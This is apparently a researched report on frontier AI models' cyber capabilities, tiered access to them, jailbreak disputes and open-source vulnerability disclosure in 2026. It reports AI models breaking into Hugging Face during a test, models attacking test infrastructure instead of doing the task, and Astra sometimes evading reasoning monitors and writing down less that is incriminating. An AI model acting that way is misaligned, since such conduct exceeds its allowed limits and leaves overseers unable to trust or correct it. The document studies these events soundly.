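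The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The Decoder reported that a newer version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished in six of ten attempts.

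These tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but the simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, and the model started with access to it and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The evidence for withholding the model was therefore strongest for attacks on small organisations with poor security, few of which were in Project Glasswing.

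### From 50 organisations to the public in two months

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic required each to meet its security requirements. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA were among those with access.

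Anthropic acknowledged that 200 members were far too few. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so the members were at most about one in a thousand of those who would need them. Anthropic wanted to release models of this class to everyone but said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had strong enough safeguards to do so.

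One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The company credited months of work on them, but this description is hard to reconcile with the statement from a week earlier. Anthropic released the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with all the safeguards, and to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions.

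Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also check for distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all users, and people who work in security would have triggered them much more often.

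Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak would work for a range of harmful tasks. Bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

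### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for the company. The order covered only those two models and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

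The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, and that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

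The government acted because somebody had got past a safeguard, while Anthropic judged the bypass by whether it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension took little away from attackers. But Anthropic's own product was at stake, and the government, faced with a bypass three days after launch, could not rule out that someone would find a worse one.

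Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more innocent requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day, while Glasswing members abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

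The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could obtain it. The June bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks, similar to the ones software vendors use for bugs, and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

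### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets two upper levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

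On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still preparing. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated a model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-days it had found itself. In tests led by human experts, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system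 from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI worried that a person could misuse Astra, or that Astra could attack something without being asked. Other OpenAI models had already done so in July, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the break-in led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and tighten its controls. A later simulation tempted models to attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

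OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not with writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers, whom it declined to name. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would widen access once it was confident that Astra was properly calibrated to help defenders while limiting misuse.

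OpenAI planned to provide the wider access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, which already had two levels. OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for finding flaws, analysing malware and testing patches, and that Daybreak Red offers models with special training in cybersecurity for authorised research on exploits. It planned to open Astra's advanced abilities through Blue first.

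Anthropic had withheld its first model of this class from the public for two months. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, though it had delayed the model by several weeks before that. OpenAI defined the Critical threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient, so the public had to rely heavily on the company's judgement.

### How tiered access works

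In August Anthropic offered Mythos 5's abilities to more defenders through security companies' products, and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). On 6 October it replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved Project Glasswing members into the highest one. The conditions below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

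| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | 25 | None |

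An applicant first proves who they are. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. This makes it harder for someone who has lost access to return under a new name. But these checks don't show what an applicant intends to do, and a criminal may use a stolen account or a front company.

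The applicant then describes the work. For the Red Team tier, a company's own testing team must provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and confirm that the owner of each system has agreed to the testing. Anthropic can check a certificate against a public register, but it cannot easily check whether an approved user will later use an exploit to test a bank's defences or to rob the bank.

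An honest organisation can also lose control of its access. In April, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though not for hacking. Anthropic was investigating whether they got in through a supplier's systems. The tiers now require organisations to use multi-factor authentication and frequently replace the keys that programs use to connect to the model. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Each new member still adds staff and suppliers who might let someone in, just as each vendor who knew of the DNS flaw in 2008 might have leaked it.

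Once a user has access, the next barrier is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, but this helps only if OpenAI has identified the right accounts.

Classifiers work alongside the refusals, and their designers choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still finds nothing dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop even work unrelated to security. The tiers loosen the cyber safeguards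 for approved users so that less of their legitimate work is blocked, but an impostor who gains approval gets the looser safeguards too.

If refusals, classifiers and later monitoring each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the mistakes are related, because a request that looks innocent enough to pass one safeguard will often pass the others. The three together would still stop more attacks than any one alone, but more than one in a thousand would get through.

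Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, with exemptions for some organisations, to look for attacks spread over many requests, which no single request would reveal. But a review after the event may come too late. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Fortune. For Astra, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can stop a task while it runs. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

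As a last resort, Anthropic can narrow or end an organisation's access if it sees a breach of its rules. Withdrawing access does not remove exploits the model has already written. It can also harm defenders, as it did in June, when the government's order left Glasswing members unable to use Mythos 5.

### Who gets protection first

The case for releasing a model to defenders first resembles the case for warning software vendors before the public. If Microsoft and the Linux developers find flaws before attackers have an equally good model, their fixes protect people who never use the model, such as the staff of a hospital that installs the next update. This supports the choice of launch partners, since few organisations could protect so many others.

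But a hospital also has its own network, with old machines and faulty settings that no vendor will fix for it. AISI's results suggest that these models are most reliable at attacking weakly defended networks like this. The eleven launch partners were all American, and operators of power, water and health services mostly had to wait until June. The October rules opened the Defense tier to individuals with a paid plan, so an independent researcher could apply six months after the launch partners got access. Small organisations that can afford it can also hire an approved security company, whose staff use the model and pass on the finished results.

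Foreign organisations face a further obstacle because Anthropic and the American government jointly review every application for the highest tier. The government may know more than Anthropic about who is dangerous, but it also has its own rivals and interests, and in June it cut off access for allies along with everybody else. A company that runs a foreign power grid therefore has reason to doubt that it could rely on this access in an emergency.

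Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Access affects competition as well as safety, because a security company with a better model can sell a better service. Anthropic keeps most of the members' names secret, which makes it hard to tell whether it chose them for their importance to the public or to Anthropic. It may have good reasons for the secrecy, since attackers could use a list of members to decide whose systems to target to reach the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work. Such a body would have no product to sell, and it could publish its criteria and hear appeals.

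Both companies sell the models they call dangerous, so their warnings also serve as advertisements. Critics made the same complaint about GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. For Mythos Preview, there is outside evidence from AISI, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded that it supported a position between hype and dismissal. The stronger reason for suspicion is that the companies decide when their safeguards are good enough, and they earn more if they decide sooner.

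A head start helps defenders only if they can use it to fix flaws, and an attacker needs just one important flaw that they missed. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, predicted that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term because patching flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic agreed that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. If so, giving access to another hundred organisations would produce more reports for the same overworked maintainers, and funding repairs might do more good than widening access.

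### How long the head start lasts

Tiered access controls only the developer's own model. It stops protecting anyone once an attacker can download one that is just as good.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on the simulated company network. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the short tasks. On the network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It was less confident in the seven-month figure because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A separate US government assessment, by CAISI, found GLM-5.2's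 overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of about six months.

The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. The downloadable models were much cheaper to run. A long attack attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far. An attacker using a cheaper model can try many more targets for the same money.

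If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against that prediction because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both improved unusually sharply in April, and downloadable models might not repeat the jump. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

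A later test supports the longer estimates. The Decoder reported that the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but far behind the leading American models. K3 helped write exploits without refusing. The institutes compared K3 with a group of leading models, so the test does not show exactly how far it was behind Mythos Preview.

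Even by the shortest estimate, vendors will have longer than Project Zero's 90 days to fix a flaw before attackers have a comparable model. Users will have much less time to install the fix, and many were slow to install patches after the DNS repair of 2008 and before WannaCry. If a vendor spends four months finding and fixing a flaw, its customers may have no time left to install the fix.

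## Project Glasswing's reports: thousands of flaws and few recorded fixes

While its partners used Claude Mythos Preview on their own systems, Anthropic ran that model and other Claude models on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026 the models had found 37,966 suspected flaws, and Anthropic knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. A week later the security firm VulnCheck, working from another part of Anthropic's records, counted 217 fixes and wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure". Both counts are tiny compared with the number of findings, but they don't by themselves show whether the findings were poor or too few people were available to deal with them.

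### From a model's suspicion to a fix

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced and nobody has checked. Anthropic normally passes it to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the fault, decides whether it is a real bug and how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the report must say that an AI found the flaw and include a suggested patch if Anthropic has one. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace with the maintainers before sending a large batch of reports to one project.

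For reports sent before 2027, maintainers have 90 days and can ask for 14 more if they are making progress. If they do not answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the case to an outside coordinator. From January 2027 it will wait 15 days instead of 30, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a coded fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. Anthropic adds the severity after it sends the report, and the project's name after the disclosure period ends.

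One flaw that reached the end of this process was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file digitally signed by a trusted authority. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, and built a working exploit. An attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the device and its owner. wolfSSL had a patch for the flaw, CVE-2026-5194, by 22 May, when Anthropic publicly described the danger. Anthropic held back the full technical analysis for some weeks longer. It now lists the flaw by name, with a critical rating, among 13 CVE records for wolfSSL.

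Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release their fix. Even if every flaw were patched by this measure, devices, billions of them in this case, would stay vulnerable until the fixes were installed.

### How the November counts fit together

Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals on a dashboard. By 2 November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, but only 1,862 had gone through the firms. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

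Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, worked from the ledger instead and published his results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how he sorted the 7,349 entries.

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
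| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The last three groups total 5,276 entries, including the thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked. Poireault was therefore too generous in describing the entries as validated flaws.

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings. That percentage covers the whole process from the first suspicion onwards, and it is low mainly because maintainers have never seen most of the findings. The fixes are 4% of the 5,276 live entries. This is closer to a measure of repair, though the live entries still include flaws that Anthropic had not reported and others that it had reported only days before.

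Anthropic's own count of fixes is nearly three times as high. The two records almost agree on the number of reports, since the ledger's 4,866 and 217 add up to 5,083 and the dashboard shows 5,087, but they differ on how many of those reports had led to a fix. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic currently waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, and the ledger probably still lists the flaw as only reported during that time. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them.

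In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared 421 fixes on the dashboard with 202 in the ledger and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. In November he still based his argument on the lower count, writing that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months. Repairs were slow but had not stopped, since the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period.

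### Testing VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and a dispute with a famous AI company is good publicity for it. But it works from public records, so anyone can repeat its calculations. Some of its conclusions are better supported than others.

Its reading of the duplicates is wrong. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 therefore reflects repeat findings by Claude and doesn't show whether outsiders found the flaws. Garrity took it as proof of his September warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic withheld them. His September article had better evidence for that warning, a count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

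In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports straight to maintainers. By November it counted only 3,225, after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. Unless something else explains the drop, about a third of the reports were repeats or mistakes, and maintainers had to work out which ones.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were real. The percentage is correct under Anthropic's broad definition, which includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. It also covers only the findings that the firms reviewed. They started with the ones that looked most serious, so the percentage can't safely be applied to the other 30,000.

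He also argues about how dangerous the flaws are, pointing out that attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws whose CVE records he credits to Anthropic. One of the two let a stranger read the database behind a website that ran the publishing software Ghost. The low number could mean either that the flaws were useless to attackers or that the disclosure process got them fixed in time.

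The largest gap in VulnCheck's case is that the ledger does not cover partners' work on their own code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its browser, Firefox 150, which is more than all the fixes marked in the ledger. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including about 400 at Cloudflare. Companies can repair their own products without waiting for anyone, and customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a weaker model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders have little to check them against. Quartz (2026) reported that until May the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, a rule they had wanted themselves.

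The criticism largely holds for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. All of those reports were more than 90 days old by the end of August. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for these flaws, fewer than 40% of the 1,596 had been fixed. Some of the rest were probably invalid or duplicates, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports unchecked at the maintainers' request. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes, because projects often fix bugs without announcing it.

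### Is human checking the bottleneck?

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault before his article appeared, but it had already given its explanation in October. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the rest.

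About 28,000 findings remained in November, excluding those the firms had reviewed and those Anthropic had sent on unchecked. At 1,000 reviews a month, the firms would need more than two years to review them, even if Claude found no more bugs. But the number of candidates grew by nearly 9,000 in the month after that post.

Findings also pile up after they have been checked. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had been reported. Some of the others were duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting because neither it nor the firms have the capacity to report them. Maintainers had fixed only one in eight of the reported flaws, so if Anthropic hired twice as many reviewers, most of the extra reports would join the maintainers' queue.

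### The maintainers' workload

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. They were also getting reports from many others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets around 70. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

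The reports have improved, which makes them harder to ignore. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended the project's bug bounty in January because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. By the summer, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation was saying that maintainers' main problem had become the number of genuine findings. Other companies are adding to that number. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks system that spent two months reading the code of open-source projects and reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 of them, only 85 of which matched flaws already on record.

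Anthropic responded to its own backlog by launching OSS Scanner, a free service, on 8 October. The maintainers of an important open-source project can ask for regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models and receive the results immediately. But no person reviews the reports first, so some will be wrong, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Maintainers have to do the checking that the six firms would have done. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

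Early results vary a great deal. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reported a test of 97 findings in which 85 met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Stenberg's experience was much worse. On 6 November he said that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose status was public, nine were still waiting for a verdict. Of the 25 he had decided on, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. An earlier batch of five had produced one confirmed vulnerability.

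Results from one project cannot establish the scanner's accuracy, and a report rejected as a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug. But Stenberg's verdicts on whether a bug is a vulnerability count for more than a hired firm's, because a project's maintainers decide what their software is supposed to withstand. A reproducible crash may not be a vulnerability if users can trigger it only by attacking their own computers.

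### Deadlines when reports arrive by the hundred

Disclosure deadlines exist because companies used to ignore reports that they had the staff to handle, but the threat of publication can't give a volunteer with hundreds of reports more time to work on them. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A project that worked on one at a time would fix six in 90 days, so if 100 arrived together, it would miss the deadline on 94. A project that could handle ten at once would still miss it on 40, or on 80 if the deadline were 30 days. Publishing the rest would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws.

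Anthropic has been reluctant to carry out that threat. When it announced its shorter deadlines on 16 November, it acknowledged that some reports of high and critical flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, have no deadline under the policy. This spares volunteers from refuting false alarms by a deadline, but it also means that a real flaw among them can stay unfixed indefinitely without users finding out, which deadlines were meant to prevent.

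Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, drew the opposite conclusion from a similarly large number of flaws at Project Zero, which now keeps to its fixed disclosure date without negotiating. That policy is easier to defend for a team that reports mostly to large companies. Anthropic's practice of agreeing on a pace beforehand makes more sense for volunteers, but it leaves some confirmed flaws waiting to be reported. The deadline starts only with the report, so until then there is no deadline and nobody who could repair the flaw knows about it. For the software's users, this has the same effect as suppression, even though Anthropic intends to report the flaw eventually.

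Anthropic shortened its deadlines because it believes flaws are being rediscovered more often, but it has not published a rate of rediscovery. If it is right about the trend, both kinds of waiting have become more dangerous, and only faster repair helps with both.

### Money, ready-made patches and severity ratings

According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's $35 million fund of credits will go towards patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Money helps most when it pays for people's time, but credits can only pay for a model to draft a fix, not for a volunteer to take a month off work and review it. Five industry groups have also formed since May to help open-source projects with repairs. The American government is planning a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which could at least merge reports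 of the same flaw before they reach Torvalds's mailing list.

A ready-made patch saves the maintainers from writing one, but they still have to understand the flaw, confirm that the patch fixes it, and test that nothing else breaks, because a faulty update to a library like wolfSSL would spread to everything built on it. So patches probably help most with simple mistakes, such as a missing check on input length, and least with design flaws.

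Ranking flaws by severity would let a volunteer fix the ten worst first, provided that the ratings separate them from the rest. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. With so many flaws rated as urgent, Claude's ratings do little to help a volunteer choose which to fix first. The outside firms were closer to Claude, giving the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, though they agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. The ratings will matter more from January, when new deadlines will give a maintainer 15 fewer days if a flaw's rating is exaggerated and they don't dispute it. If they do, Anthropic will generally accept their view.

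Anthropic has argued that fixing bugs one by one scales poorly. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Claude searched 25 projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. One was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. After Anthropic reported its findings, the developers released version 10.6, which put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who had not yet logged in. A change like this reduces the danger from every undiscovered flaw in that code, and the maintainers need to review it only once.

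## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the protection of essential services

OpenSSH's developers could choose when to release their redesign. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, another open-source project that much of the internet relies on, had to publish a fix a day early because news of it had leaked.

PHP is a programming language that web servers run to build pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, it runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known, including those built with WordPress, Drupal and Magento. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reported that the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

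On 21 October the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explained that they could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both arose from how PHP cleaned up after a failed request. It could treat half-prepared data as complete, or leave data from one request in memory where it affected the next. An attacker might also read passwords and keys from the server's memory.

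Because the flaws were in PHP itself, a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes, and updating WordPress did not help. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warned that PHP also runs inside firewalls, phone systems and control panels, whose owners may not know it is there.

### Found again within two weeks

The Foundation had seen signs of the first flaw in 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), which summarises the Foundation's own review, describes how a developer noticed the problem while fixing faults found by an outside security audit. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, so clearer problems came first. Some possible repairs might also have broken existing programs or made it easier to crash a server, and others required changes to extensions that other people maintained. The security team wanted agreement among the developers but could not get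 it, so the work stalled. The Foundation later called this a structural failure and is changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

On 30 July 2026 Calif, a Californian security firm, began auditing PHP at the Foundation's request. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme to help open-source projects find and repair flaws. Ryan Austin of Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and, on 11 August, reported a way to exploit the 2024 problem. OpenAI's researchers independently traced the same cause that day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, started its own investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*.

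Calif's and Wiz's reports were therefore 13 days apart, and Wiz's work took only five days. Lowenstein Sandler dates the first report to 1 August, which would make the gap 23 days. Either gap is very short for a flaw that had gone unexploited for more than a decade. Ablon and Bogart studied private exploits in 2017 and found that, after a year, other people had discovered and disclosed only 5.7% of the underlying flaws.

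A single case cannot replace that rate, and this one attracted attention partly because several teams succeeded. The teams were also less independent than they look. Calif used OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme, so the match on 11 August is weak evidence of independent discovery. The Geek's *ИИ нашёл критические уязвимости в PHP* reported that Wiz's tools included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If so, the case fits Herr and colleagues' warning that people who search the same code with the same fuzzer tend to find the same bugs.

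It is also unclear how much the findings overlapped. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* relayed OpenAI's statement that Wiz had found both flaws, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) credited Wiz with one additional flaw. @IT said Wiz had reported another route of attack. There is therefore stronger evidence that separate teams found the same weak part of PHP than that they found identical exploits.

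Wiz credited its own specialists as well as the models, and Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug with "simple prompts". But Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, reported Wiz's estimate that, with the models' help, one of its researchers had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months.

Silence about such flaws would have protected PHP's users only until someone malicious tried to exploit them. By August 2026, two firms had each developed an attack from the code, within two weeks of each other, using at least one model that was also available to others. Tom's Hardware raised the argument that such flaws could be left alone because nobody could have exploited them without AI, which made them effectively harmless. That was roughly the Foundation's position in 2024, and it was reasonable then.

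### Seventy-one days of preparation

The repair took 71 days from Calif's report because it required major changes to the core of PHP. This is within Project Zero's current 90-day limit. A 30-day limit would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported another route of attack.

During those weeks, WordPress, Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services also learned of the flaws, and Linux distributors received the patches early so that they could prepare their own packages. OpenAI and its partners contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The release was due on 22 October.

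The plan failed two days before that. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the Foundation's account of the failure with Fastly's traffic records. Amazon's records also show attempted attacks on its decoy servers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate, without technical details |
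| 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it forward a day |
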